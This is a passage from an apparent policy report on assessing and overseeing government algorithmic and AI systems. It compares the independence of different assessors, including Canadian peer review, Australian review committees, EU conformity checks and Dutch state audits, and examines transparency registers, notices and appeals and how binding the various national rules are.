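Critics' complaint that the method is vague is true of its last step, where two officials can agree that the first fraud score wrongly flags 730 people and disagree about whether that is acceptable. The earlier steps are firmer, because lawyers can usually say whether a statute mentions electricity records. Using a points system doesn't remove the disagreement, because whoever sets the weights has already decided how much privacy matters, and an officer who fills in the form never sees the reasons. If the reasons are written down, a claimant's lawyer can at least challenge them.

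The work also takes a lot of staff time. If six people attend four three-hour meetings, they spend 72 hours before anyone drafts a report. Small municipalities may also struggle to find a human rights lawyer. But 72 hours is a small amount of time to spend on a system that could stop thousands of payments. Agencies can share assessments of similar systems and get free help. For example, *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, takes public authorities through five phases.

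A third complaint is that the agency that wants the system also assesses it. The welfare agency chooses which alternatives to consider, and can make its score look necessary by comparing it only with random checks. Supporters reply that the agency knows its own work best and that courts can review the result. But a court case may take years. SyRI's legislation had been in force for about five years before the judgment. The expert audit in the European Law Institute's rules is a better answer because it comes before anyone is harmed.

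The method's most serious weakness is that it has no fixed point at which an agency must stop. An official who has announced a project can nearly always find one more safeguard and declare the remaining interference proportionate. A single numerical limit for every system would be arbitrary, since wrongly sending 700 people a letter is much less serious than wrongly stopping 700 payments. But an agency can set limits for its own system before it sees the results. The welfare agency could commit to dropping the score if more than three-quarters of flags are wrong, or if it can't explain a flag to the person concerned. Legislators can go further and ban a practice outright, as the EU did with social scoring, so that no assessment can justify it.

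## Who does the assessing

An agency that sets limits for its own fraud score also decides whether the score has stayed within them, unless someone else checks. The value of that check depends partly on the checker's independence, which is a matter of degree. Three questions help to measure it:

- Who pays the assessor?
- Who chooses what the assessor sees?
- Who can overrule or suppress the finding?

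A consultant hired by the housing agency may soften a report in the hope of another contract. If the agency shares only the test questions its chatbot answered well, even an honest consultant will miss the errors. A critical report changes little if the agency can ignore it and launch the chatbot anyway.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses what the assessor sees | Who can overrule or suppress the finding |
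|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The agency | The project team | The agency |
| US internal review | The agency | The agency | The official who accepts the risk can overrule it, but must receive the comments |
| Canadian peer review | The department, if it pays at all | Mostly the department | The department can reject the advice, and sometimes publish only a summary |
| Australian committees and boards | The government that set them up | Mostly the agency | The agency can reject the advice |
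| EU self-declared conformity | The provider | The provider | The provider, until an authority inspects |
| EU outside body | The provider | The provider supplies the file; the body can ask for more | The body can refuse a certificate |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | The organisation | The organisation sets the scope; the certifier picks samples | The certifier can refuse a certificate |
| State auditor | The state | The auditor | Ministers can reject the advice but can't stop publication |

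### Review by colleagues

Self-assessment can involve people outside the project team. In Western Australia, the agency's AI governance team must lead or review it, and an executive must approve it. The WA Government (2025) also tells agencies to repeat the assessment at key milestones, starting before they invest money or make a public commitment, which is sensible because a team can still drop the idea easily then. However, everyone involved works for the agency that wants the system, so the assessment is not independent of it.

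The US rules for high-impact AI require a review by someone inside the agency who took no part in development. The agency must include the reviewer's comments in the impact assessment and show them to the official who accepts the risk. That official can still accept the risk, but the assessment will record any problems the reviewer raised. The rules don't specify what the reviewer should know about AI, and they allow the reviewer and the project team to have the same boss. The agency's chief AI officer can waive the review in some cases.

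### Canada's peer review

Canadian departments must get a peer review for any system at Level II or above. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* calls for at least one expert and a single report at Levels II and III. Level IV requires at least two experts and two independent reports, which makes it harder for one reviewer to talk another out of an objection. Reviewers can come from other public bodies, universities, civil society groups or private firms, and normally need five years of relevant work experience.

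The reviewer starts by comparing the department's answers in the impact questionnaire with its documents, to confirm the impact level. If the answers need correcting, the reviewer should stop until the department has dealt with the problem. This is useful because a department can lower its score by claiming enough safeguards, and the reviewer may be the first outsider to ask whether those safeguards exist. The reviewer then examines the data, fairness, privacy, security and the model, but doesn't have to rerun the department's tests. The guide suggests allowing one to three months.

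Departments control much of the process. They choose the reviewers, write the terms of the work and assemble the documents. The guide permits payment for a review but lists it as a possible conflict of interest, and advises paying the reviewer's institution where possible. It also warns against two departments reviewing each other's systems, since each would have a reason to be lenient. The finished report goes to the assistant deputy minister responsible for the program that will use the system.

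The department must publish the report before launch. If security, privacy or intellectual property prevents full disclosure, it can publish a plain-language summary and explain why. The department writes that summary "in consultation with the reviewer". The reviewer has agreed to keep the review confidential, so may be unable to correct a flattering version in public. Requiring the reviewer to approve the summary would fix this with little extra work.

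The highest-risk systems have also needed approval from outside the department. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive required the department's most senior official to approve Level III systems and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, to approve Level IV systems. That version also let departments publish a system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of commissioning a review. Journal referees might have spotted a flaw in the method but would have had no reason to check the department's questionnaire.

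### Australian review committees

Agencies in New South Wales must send systems with a high or critical risk to the state's AI Review Committee. The NSW Government says these would include a public chatbot that helps people apply for services, so the housing chatbot would also go to the committee.

The NSW Government appointed Edward Santow, a former national Human Rights Commissioner, as the committee's independent chair, along with seven new members. Digital NSW's *AI Review Committee* lists 12 people, most of them from universities, companies and non-profit bodies. The others include the head of Digital NSW, which runs the assessment framework, and an assistant commissioner of police. A police officer can tell the committee how officers would use a face-matching tool, but should step aside when the committee assesses one that belongs to the police.

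Brookes reports in *NSW govt to refresh AI framework* that the committee passed about a dozen projects in its first year, all of which needed changes first. They included face matching to speed up background checks on people who work with children. This suggests that reviewers find problems that project teams have missed or accepted. It is hard to say how serious those problems were, because a new sentence in a privacy notice and a redesigned model would both count as changes. The projects were also expensive or risky, so they are weak evidence about ordinary systems.

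The committee can only advise, and agencies keep "full decision-making authority". An agency might still find it awkward to ignore a panel of well-known experts, especially if something later went wrong.

Western Australia's board, whose advice is also not binding, is weaker because an agency can continue a project while the board is still reviewing it. The board could therefore recommend a safeguard after the system has already started turning people away.

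The federal government set up its own committee in June 2026. The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) named six members, all from federal bodies, with its chief executive as chair. They advise on new uses that remain high-risk after safeguards, on uses that agencies consider especially sensitive, complex or novel, and on serious incidents once the agency has finished its own response. The Digital Transformation Agency plans for the committee to begin with one or two projects in late 2026 and move to reviewing every high-risk case, meeting every six weeks.

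Before the launch, iTnews' *Government minds to dominate federal AI oversight committee* contrasted the all-government membership with an earlier review of the public service that called for more outside influence. Government employees can still be independent of the agency under review. The Privacy Commissioner, one of the six, has a legal role separate from the departments that use AI. The chair's position is more awkward because the Digital Transformation Agency both encourages agencies to adopt AI and writes the rules they follow.

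#### Who decides what reaches the committee

The committee's membership matters less if risky projects never reach it. Federal agencies refer a use of AI to the committee when its residual risk is high, but they estimate that risk themselves. An agency that is optimistic about its safeguards can therefore keep a project from the committee, unless it considers the use sensitive, complex or novel.

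Western Australia also uses residual risk to decide which projects go to its board, along with those that cost more than 5 million Australian dollars, receive money from a particular state fund or fall into a high-risk category. In New South Wales, inherent risk determines the referral, so an agency can't avoid the committee by promising better safeguards.

### Conformity and certification in Europe and elsewhere

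Under the EU's AI Act, most providers of listed high-risk systems will assess their own compliance and declare it. A company that sells software for scoring benefit claims, for example, will choose the evidence, judge it and sign the declaration. Outside bodies, called notified bodies, mainly check some biometric systems and products such as medical devices that already need outside checks. A provider of a biometric system can avoid the outside check if it has fully applied the relevant European standards.

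The provider pays the notified body and can usually choose which one to use, so providers may look for a lenient one. But a notified body can demand more evidence and refuse a certificate, which gives it more power than any of the Australian committees has. Self-declaration is faster and cheaper, and national authorities can inspect a system later, but by then the software may already have harmed people.

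Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI within an organisation, creates a similar conflict of interest because the organisation pays the certifier. The organisation also chooses which of its activities the certificate covers. The certifier chooses which records to examine and which staff to interview, and can withhold the certificate. A housing agency whose vendor offers such a certificate should ask to see its scope, since it might cover the vendor's head office but not the team that built the chatbot.

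### The Carnegie Mellon prototype

Outside reviewers also need a method. Kim and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, built one for what they call third-party assurance. By "third party" they mean people outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, so an employee from another part of the same agency would qualify. Their prototype has four instruments:

1. A responsibility matrix sets out what leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and affected communities should each do, from choosing the problem to monitoring the finished system.
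2. An interview protocol gives the assessor questions for each of these roles.
3. A maturity matrix rates each part of the work as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. The way the team worked and the result it achieved get separate ratings.
4. A report template combines the ratings into an overall grade, with recommendations.

For example, one part of the maturity matrix covers how well a system fits into existing work. A team gets the lowest rating for its process if it never considered how staff do the job now, and the lowest rating for its outcome if the current way is better in every relevant respect.

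One of the four overall grades is "inadequate access to perform the evaluation". This is a good idea that governments could copy, because it makes the lack of access the main finding. In most of the arrangements above, an agency that withholds documents gets a less complete report, and readers may not notice what is missing.

#### What the trials found

The tool in the public-sector trial was for allocating housing assistance, and a large agency was still testing it. The researchers interviewed one leader, three people who had designed, built and deployed the tool, and three of its users. One user wanted concrete information about the model's downstream effects on people but had no way to get it. Three successive teams had worked on the project, which left gaps in what people could remember.

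The interviews also exposed a weakness in the method. The same user struggled with questions about technical work and thought that people in need of housing might not understand those questions at all. The researchers did not interview anyone who needed housing.

Their other case was a tool for tagging documents at a private company. An interviewee said the project began because the business wanted to show that it was doing something with AI. Developers had not consulted the intended users properly, and the company never deployed the tool. The researchers conclude that assurance would have been most useful at the very beginning, before anyone had built anything.

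They also gave six experts a ten-minute presentation of the method and then interviewed them. The experts worked in finance, car manufacturing and a non-profit organisation, and the researchers found them through their own contacts and by referral. Most thought the method was thorough and easy to learn. One called it too general, and three warned that assessors might make errors, for example because their skills or judgements differed. One of those three also could not "fathom" any past employer agreeing to third-party assurance.

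#### What remains unproven

The researchers present all this as exploratory evidence. They had planned for assessors to examine data, code and models as well as interview people, but they did not collect the data used, the recorded model performance or the documentation in either trial. The trials therefore tested the interviews much more than the assessment of outcomes. The researchers also do not claim to have shown that a better process leads to a better system. They suggest a study that would apply the method to some projects, leave others to their usual practices, and follow both for years.

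Part of the funding came from a university centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance services and could gain from a larger market for them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology also contributed. The PwC money is a good reason for someone else to repeat the trials, preferably in a government agency with full access to the system, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

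### State auditors

Many countries already have a body that can inspect government agencies without being invited. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published an AI accountability framework in 2021. It covers governance, data, performance and monitoring, and gives auditors questions and procedures for each. Agencies can prepare by using the same questions to learn what auditors will look for.

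The Dutch auditors have gone further in publishing results for named systems. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021) found that the government had no adequate quality requirements for algorithms. The auditors could analyse the algorithms they examined, which were not "black boxes". They then wrote basic requirements in consultation with many public bodies.

They used it the next year on nine algorithms from nine organisations. As the Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) explains, they chose algorithms in current use, looking for ones with a large effect on people or businesses and a high risk of irresponsible use. They also wanted a mix of simple and complex systems from different fields. Three met all the basic requirements:

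| Organisation | What the algorithm did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office | Decided whether people were medically fit to drive | Met all requirements |
| Judicial collection agency | Matched traffic fines to number plates | Met all requirements |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Checked whether benefit payments were in order | Met all requirements |
| Police | Forecast where and when incidents were likely | Several failings, including no check for bias |
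| Migration directorate | Checked whether foreign nationals had already registered | Several failings, including unclear responsibilities after outsourcing |
| Identity data office | Assessed the quality of passport photographs | Several failings, including no way to verify the results itself |
| Enterprise agency | Assessed claims for pandemic support | Weak IT controls |
| Benefits department | Awarded housing benefit | Weak IT controls |
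| Social Insurance Bank | Assessed state pension applications | Weak IT controls |

Some failures were basic. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The identity office had outsourced its photograph checker and could not tell whether it treated everyone's photographs correctly, which could lead to discrimination. The driver testing office passed even though its algorithm partly automated a serious decision, so a high-stakes system can meet the requirements. Because the auditors deliberately looked for risky algorithms, the results don't mean that two-thirds of all Dutch government algorithms would fail.

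The minister responsible for digital policy promised to work with the organisations on the problems. The police and the migration service were less receptive, and the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) called their responses "particularly worrying". The auditors could criticise both bodies publicly but couldn't make either change its system.

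They also warned against assuming that switching an algorithm off is safe. After the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one that assessed applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and got fewer warnings of possible misuse.

#### Later Dutch audits

*Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (Dutch News, 2024) reports that in October 2024 the auditors counted 433 AI systems that the government was using or had tested, and found that the risks of about half had not been properly assessed. Detailed audits can cover only a small share of these systems, since examining all of them would take 49 audits at nine systems each.

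In May 2026 the Algemene Rekenkamer, the Dutch court of audit, reported on iTrechter, which the police use to pick out possibly suspicious cars from camera scans of passing traffic. Officers then decide whether to stop a car. The court's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV* describes a test against 48 risks, most of which the police controlled well or partly. The police had to justify each search profile, a public prosecutor reviewed it, and no profile could run for more than a year.

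But the police had never carried out the data protection assessment that the law requires. In the Vaste commissie voor Digitale Zaken's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a parliamentary committee's list of questions and answers, the auditors say that about half of the profiles they examined did not explicitly explain why the personal data was necessary. The police had also taken no measures against indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage. For example, a profile based on a type of car could discriminate in this way if one community drives it more than others.

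The police did better than in 2022, but with a different algorithm, so the earlier audit may not explain the improvement. Auditors found a gap on bias both times. Parts of iTrechter's software were also so old that the police could not always demonstrate whether it met normal security standards, which limited the audit in a way that no right of access can fix.

### Insiders and outsiders

Insiders know the work, can get documents without negotiating a contract, and are present early. A benefits officer may already know which honest claims tend to look fraudulent, while an outside statistician might take months to find out. Before development began on the failed document tool at Carnegie Mellon's private company, someone needed to ask its intended users what they wanted. A reviewer who arrived shortly before launch would have been too late to save the money.

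The case for outside assessors is that people are more likely to trust them and to speak candidly to them. A claimant has little reason to trust an agency's favourable verdict on its own fraud score. Staff may also tell an outsider things that they wouldn't put in a form for their own executive to sign. An employee told the researchers, who had promised anonymity, that the document team's project existed because the business wanted to show it was doing something with AI. The team seems unlikely to have written that in a self-assessment.

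Defenders of internal review reply that outsiders often see too little to be useful and have no firm standards to judge by. The evidence supports them on both points. Kim and colleagues did not get as far as examining model performance, and the Dutch auditors had to write their own requirements before they could begin. Governments can fix both problems, however. Canada's directive, for instance, reserves the government's right to test proprietary software and to authorise outsiders to audit it. Without such a clause, an agency may have no more access than its reviewer, as the Dutch identity office found with its photograph checker.

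Governments can use both kinds of reviewer at different times. Insiders are better placed to question a project while it is still an idea. Outsiders should check high-risk projects before launch, using published criteria and with a right to see the system. The last of the three questions about independence probably matters most. The Dutch auditors are publicly funded, but they choose their own cases and ministers can't suppress the results. In practice, they are more independent than an unpaid expert whose report the agency can keep secret.

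This doesn't mean outside reviewers should be able to block a system. They don't run the service, and an agency that needed their permission could blame them when something went wrong. The Digital Transformation Agency says it keeps its committee advisory because agencies remain responsible for their own risks. A government could keep that responsibility clear and still give the advice more weight by requiring any agency that rejects a recommendation to publish its reasons before launch. Canada already asks departments to write such a response, but only encourages them to publish it.

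## What the public is told and how people can object

When an agency publishes its reasons for rejecting a reviewer's advice, outsiders can judge those reasons. But a claimant whose payments have stopped needs to know that a fraud score led to the investigation, which facts the score relied on, and how to challenge the result. Governments can publish the assessment of a system, list the system in a register, or notify the people it affects.

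| What the government discloses | Who can use it | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The assessment | Researchers, journalists, auditors, campaigners | Check the agency's reasoning and dispute the risk level |
| An entry in a register | Legislators, journalists, other agencies | Learn that the system exists and ask for documents |
| A notice and explanation | The affected person and their lawyer | Correct a fact, ask for a review, appeal |

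Disclosing that a system exists, publishing its error rates and explaining individual decisions serve different purposes, so one can't replace another. Suppose a fraud score wrongly flags 12.5% of innocent renters and 5.6% of innocent homeowners. A renter can use a full explanation of her own flag to correct the income on her record, but she would need the published error rates to see the gap between the groups. Those rates wouldn't help a researcher fix any particular renter's case. Both have to know that the score exists before they will look into it.

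### Canada's assessments and register

Canadian departments must publish the results of an impact assessment before a system goes into production. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also requires them to publish information on how well the system meets its objectives, and to release custom source code that the government owns, except for classified data and anything that access-to-information law would protect.

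These duties apply only to systems covered by the directive on automated decisions. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) cites a separate count in which only 4% of 303 automated tools had a publicly available government assessment. The public therefore has no assessment to read for most of these tools. Some of them may not have needed one, so the figure doesn't show how often departments broke the rule.

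In November 2025 Canada opened a register with a wider scope. It lists 409 systems from 42 federal bodies, including the tax agency, which the directive doesn't cover. Each entry gives details such as the system's purpose, users, developer, data sources and expected results. Das and colleagues analysed all 409 entries and found that 86.3% of the systems were for government employees, 44% were still in development, and 21.4% used personal information. Nearly a quarter of the entries did not specify the data.

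A tool for employees can still affect the public. Canada's border agency uses one called Fuzzy Search to match names and flag high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register, yet its entry contains almost nothing about how officers review the flags. A traveller can't tell whether an officer may ignore a flag or must search.

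Das and colleagues found similar gaps throughout. Few entries describe how staff learn to use a system or when they may depart from its output. Some present a tool as a pilot, but others stress its accuracy, and many don't mention errors. The researchers studied only the entries, not the offices, so the border agency may still train its officers well. They also did not measure how consistently different people would have coded the text, so their counts are more reliable than their judgements about what the entries leave out. The form may partly explain the gaps, since the fields they list include none for training or error rates. The government could add fields for both.

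The register also has no entry under the name Chinook, a tool that immigration officers have used since 2018 to condense visa files. The immigration department maintains that Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel and isn't AI. That may be a fair description of the software, but applicants have the same reason to want to know that an officer read a condensed version of their file, whether or not the tool is AI. The register would serve them better if it covered tools that shape decisions, including those that aren't AI.

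### Britain's transparency records

Britain published its transparency standard in November 2021, but public bodies hardly used it for more than two years. Central government departments had to start publishing records in phases from March 2024. In May 2025 the UK Government reported 59 records, 53 of them added in the previous 12 months. A minister's letter from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill* (2025), mentions 14 new records on one day in December 2024, just after a House of Lords debate.

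By January 2025, government bodies had published 33 records under the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. That month Sarah Munby, the most senior official at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, told MPs that "there's more to do on transparency", according to Computer Weekly. *Use of AI in Government* (2025), by the Public Accounts Committee of MPs, which scrutinises public spending, concluded that slow progress was putting public trust at risk. It asked the department to report within six months on how well other government bodies were complying with the standard.

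The Government Digital Service says that by the end of 2025, departments had published records for all the in-scope tools they had identified as of March that year. This did not include arm's-length bodies, which work at some distance from ministers. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, gives a total of 125 published records by April 2026.

Nobody can calculate a compliance rate from the 125 records. According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments*, no single mandatory mechanism counts every AI tool in operation. Departments identify their own tools, so a tool they overlook won't be recorded as missing.

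Public Law Project's *The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard and the need for a statutory duty* (2024), an open letter from campaigners, academics, lawyers and unions, urged ministers to make the standard a legal requirement. The number of records rose from about six to 125 in two years, which suggests that an order from the centre of government can achieve a good deal without a statute. But a statute might have let outsiders force a department to publish a missing record.

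### Australia's transparency statements

Australia's federal policy requires each agency to make one statement about its use of AI, not to record each system. Since February 2025, agencies covered by the policy have had to explain why they use AI, what kinds of work they use it for, how they monitor it, and whether the public may interact with it directly or be significantly affected by it without human review.

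Researchers and officials disagree about how many bodies have complied, mainly because they disagree about which ones the policy binds:

- The Digital Transformation Agency counts 92 bodies as bound and considers all of them compliant.
- Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026), in *AI Transparency in Practice*, collected 110 statements, some of them voluntary, and listed 30 more bodies that the policy might bind but for which they could find no statement.
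- Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*, counted 173 bodies as eligible and found statements from 101 of them, or 58%.

The government considers the 30 bodies outside the policy, according to *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026), an article from ADM+S, the research centre that published the first study. Weatherall and colleagues think some of the bodies should be bound, such as the Australian Renewable Energy Agency, but don't insist that all 30 are. The official list also contains errors, including a statement credited to a preventive health agency that closed in 2014.

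#### What the statements contain

A member of Weatherall's team read all 110 statements. Fourteen agencies reported no use of AI, and in five cases the reader couldn't tell. Another problem came from agencies that followed the rules to the letter. The Treasury, for example, denied using AI that deals directly with the public, or has a significant effect on people, "without human intervention". This could mean that:

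- the public has no contact with the Treasury's AI;
- the AI affects people, but not significantly;
- the AI affects people significantly, but a member of staff reviews its output.

Nineteen statements repeat or paraphrase the official standard. The researchers blame the standard for combining separate questions in one sentence, and they recommend asking each one separately. IP Australia's statement was more useful because it disclosed that the public interacts directly with a fully automated tool for checking trade marks.

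Pan and colleagues examined the language. The statements were short, with a median of 498 words, but had a median reading grade of about 14, which corresponds to two years of college. The measure they used, the Flesch-Kincaid grade, is:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The phrase "artificial intelligence" has eight syllables, which worsens the readability scores of any text about AI. The researchers also used a language model, GPT-5, to check whether each statement met the government's own advice on plain language. None of the 101 statements passed on simple words, and only 5% passed on jargon. The model was strict, flagging words like "assess" and "prepare", and a human researcher checked only ten of its results. Other government documents did nearly as badly, which suggests the problem is common in official writing. Neither measure shows what readers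 understood, because nobody tested the statements on members of the public.

#### Automated decisions that aren't AI

An agency can automate decisions with fixed rules and no AI, as in Australia's Robodebt scheme. According to the law firm Holding Redlich, the royal commission on that scheme recommended that agencies use their websites to explain in plain language that they automate decisions and how the process works.

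In October 2025, staff at the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, which oversees freedom of information, searched agency websites, much as a member of the public might, to see how openly agencies disclose automated decision-making. They covered 23 agencies that have legal authority to automate decisions. *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, which the office published in January 2026, reports that four agencies disclosed in their freedom of information material that they automate decisions. Nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, ten did not mention it, and none of the 23 had published a policy on it.

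These figures don't prove concealment, because an agency may have legal authority to automate without doing so, and the OAIC did not ask the agencies whether they did. It found outside evidence of likely use at only two of the 19 agencies that had not disclosed any. The other 17 may have had nothing to disclose, but a claimant has no way to know that.

Australian freedom of information law gives agencies a reason to publish their rules. An agency must not disadvantage people by applying an unpublished rule if they could lawfully have avoided the disadvantage had they known about the rule. For example, if an automated check rejects claims with earnings entered by the month instead of the fortnight, and the agency's guidance doesn't include this rule, a claimant could argue that the agency can't hold the mistake against her. From 10 December 2026, privacy law will also require many federal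 agencies to describe their automated decisions in their privacy policies.

### Notice, reasons and appeal

The Canadian directive sets out what departments must tell the individual, and in the version in force in April 2024 these duties grew with the system's impact level. Level I systems needed no notice. At Level II, departments had to give notice in plain language through every channel they used, including online, in person, by mail and by telephone. At Levels III and IV, they also had to publish a plain-language description of the system, and a person had to make the final decision.

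Departments could explain decisions made with their lowest-impact systems by publishing a general account of common results. For higher-impact systems, they had to give anyone refused a benefit or service an explanation with the refusal. Departments also had to tell people about any recourse they had. This requirement did not create a new right of appeal, so people who could not challenge a decision before the department automated it still could not.

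The American memorandum on high-impact AI requires agencies to offer an appeal where appropriate, but it has no separate minimum practice for notice. Benefit laws may require an agency to give reasons for refusing a claim, but those reasons need not mention AI. If a claimant doesn't know that the officer read only an AI summary, she has no reason to ask whether it left out her doctor's letter.

#### What visa applicants can work out

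Canada's immigration department has met most of the directive's requirements for openness about the system that sorts temporary visa applications by complexity. The system can approve eligibility in some routine cases, but only officers can refuse applications. The department published the impact assessment and a peer review by the National Research Council. The reviewers praised the model, a decision tree, for its transparency.

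*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared these documents with about 3,200 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration. Only about 160 of them (5%) were specifically about these visas. The posters were trying to guess how much money in the bank was enough, whether an American visa would help, and how long they would have to wait. One described a friend who had declared 1,500 Canadian dollars for a layover of about four hours in Canada. The refusal letter said the friend's finances were insufficient but did not say how much would have been enough.

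Applicants who post on Reddit aren't typical, since those with a refusal or a long wait have more reason to post. The study also can't show that the sorting system caused these problems, because a person wrote or approved each refusal, and applicants received vague letters before algorithms were used. But the study does show that a transparent model doesn't by itself give applicants a usable explanation, since the reviewers could follow the decision tree but the applicants had only the letter.

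The assessment rated the effect on people's rights and freedoms as little or none, partly because the system never refuses anyone. Applicants wrote about waiting while a job offer was about to expire or a baby was due. If the system puts a file in a slower queue, the applicant gets no notice and has no decision to appeal.

Officers don't see the system's rules or its analysis of an application. This protects their judgement because they can't defer to warnings they don't see. It also means an officer who refuses a visa can't explain how the system sorted the file.

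#### When a score only influenced the decision

Suppose a welfare agency's score flags a woman whose earnings change every month. A caseworker opens an investigation and writes to ask for a document, but the letter goes to an old address, and the agency stops her payments because she hasn't replied. The official reason is the missing document. If she appeals, a tribunal may consider whether she received the letter and never hear about the score.

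To make her appeal useful, the agency would have to do several things:

- mention the score in the decision letter, with the main facts behind it, such as irregular earnings;
- let her correct those facts, including ones that came from another department;
- give the case to a second official who has the power to reverse the decision and reads the file before seeing the score;
- keep paying her until the appeal ends, if she would otherwise fall into debt;
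- record the result where the score can use it, so that the same earnings don't lead to another investigation next month.

A second official who starts from the same score may repeat the first one's mistake, so it matters whether they read the score before or after the other evidence. The person flagged should also be able to challenge the flag before any formal decision, because an investigation can be a burden even when it finds nothing.

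Appeals are a poor measure of how often a system goes wrong. If an agency investigates 730 innocent people because of their scores and 5% of them complain, it will receive about 37 complaints. It could mistake this for a low error rate, when most of those wrongly investigated had decided that complaining wasn't worth the trouble.

### Reasons for withholding information

People can use published details to evade a check. If a fraud team announces that it examines only claims above €2,000, some people will claim €1,990. The risk depends on how easily people can change what the system measures. A claimant can quickly reword an answer on a form, but can't easily change the wages an employer reports to the tax office.

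Keeping criteria secret doesn't prevent gaming. Das and colleagues warn that visa applicants who have to guess the criteria may present their circumstances strategically or misrepresent them, which gives officers more to verify and could delay later applicants. Publishing the amount of money a visitor needs might encourage a few people to borrow it temporarily, but it would also spare honest applicants from applying with too little.

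The security argument against disclosure is stronger for some details than for others. The Canadian register shows that the country's grain regulator uses Darktrace, a commercial security product. An attacker could use that information, and the public has little need for it. The British officials who run the transparency standard are studying how to balance openness against such threats. Vendors also have reason to keep their methods from competitors.

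These arguments justify withholding a fraud score's exact weights and thresholds, but not hiding that the score exists, what kinds of data it uses, how often it is wrong, or how to challenge it. An agency can show the withheld details to an auditor or a judge in confidence. The Dutch government did not do even that with SyRI, which is partly why it lost in court.

Openness also takes staff time. When the OAIC proposed adding automated decisions to its publication guidelines, Australia's Department of Education agreed that transparency matters but warned of the extra administrative burden. That concern is reasonable if agencies would have to describe every simple calculator, but the burden is much easier to justify for systems that can stop someone's payments.

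### Does disclosure make agencies accountable?

Disclosure can make an agency accountable only if someone reads what it publishes, understands it, can act on it, and gets a response. The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others.

Researchers, MPs and regulators read the documents, but there is much less evidence that the public does. In August 2025 Weatherall and colleagues could find no central list of Australian statements, and very few agencies had followed the official standard's recommendation to put a link in their website's main menu. Britain keeps its records in one place. The Government Digital Service says that in March 2026 it evaluated how well these records increase public understanding and trust, but its account gives no results.

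Disclosure seems to fail most often at helping people understand. Even a careful reader can't tell from the Treasury's sentence whether its AI affects the public, or from the Canadian register what a border officer does with a flag. Experts understand more when they get fuller documents, as the peer review of the visa system shows.

Even readers who understand a document may have nobody to complain to. Of the 110 Australian statements, 11 did not report appointing an official responsible for AI, and another seven mentioned one without giving a job title or contact details. In Britain, the benefits department was using a machine learning model to flag possible fraud and stop payments before they went out, according to Public Law Project's *Poor transparency in automated systems erodes public trust Commons committee warns*. The department planned to expand the pilot but had not published an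 analysis of its effects on different groups, so campaigners could object to the secrecy but had no figures with which to show discrimination.

Governments have responded to some criticism, mostly by disclosing more. British departments published more records after the Public Accounts Committee's report, though they had already been ordered to. The Digital Transformation Agency shared its list of 92 bodies with Weatherall's team after the team published its early findings. The OAIC changed its guidelines to put its January recommendations into practice, according to its *Icon alert edition 30*.

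It is harder to find a case in which official disclosure led an agency to change the system itself. Amsterdam comes closest, having dropped variables from its welfare model after benefit recipients objected. New Orleans gave up its police analytics platform, but journalists, not the city, had revealed the contract.

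## What happens when a public body does not comply

Publicity can embarrass an agency, but it can't force the agency to finish an assessment or switch off a system. Whether anyone has the power to force it depends partly on the kind of document that contains the rule.

### How binding the rules are

Governments use five main kinds of instrument, from the strongest to the weakest:

1. A statute is a law that a legislature has passed. Courts apply it, and it can set fines and give people rights against an agency. The EU's AI Act has this force in every member state.
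2. A binding directive comes from a central body using powers that a statute gives it. Canada's Treasury Board issues its rules under the Financial Administration Act and more than 20 other laws, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Foundation Framework for Treasury Board Policies*.
3. A ministerial circular, or a memorandum from a central office, instructs departments on the authority of the people who run the government. The American memorandum on high-impact AI is of this kind, although Congress required the Office of Management and Budget to write it.
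4. A mandatory policy binds agencies as a matter of internal management. Australia's federal AI policy is an example.
5. Guidance is advice that an agency may ignore, such as the UK's ethics framework.

A stronger instrument doesn't always state a clearer consequence. The Office of Management and Budget notes that its memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a claimant can't sue an agency for breaking it. But the memorandum tells agencies to stop using high-impact AI that falls short.

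| Framework | Legal force | Deadline | Who checks | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Statute | 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses; August 2030 for many older public systems | National supervisory authorities | Orders to correct or withdraw a system; fines, if the country allows them for public bodies |
| Canada's directive on automated decisions | Binding directive | April 2020; 24 June 2026 for older systems to meet the 2025 changes | The department and the Treasury Board Secretariat | A scale from persuasion to frozen funds and dismissal |
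| US memorandum on high-impact AI | Central memorandum | 3 April 2026 | The agency's chief AI officer; the Office of Management and Budget can ask for records | The agency must stop using the AI |
| Australian federal policy | Mandatory policy | 15 December 2026 for new uses; 30 April 2027 for existing ones | The agency; the Digital Transformation Agency receives reports of high-risk uses | No penalty in the assessment rules |
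| New South Wales policy | Mandatory policy | In force since August 2026 | The agency; a review committee for high and critical risks | Advice that the agency can reject |
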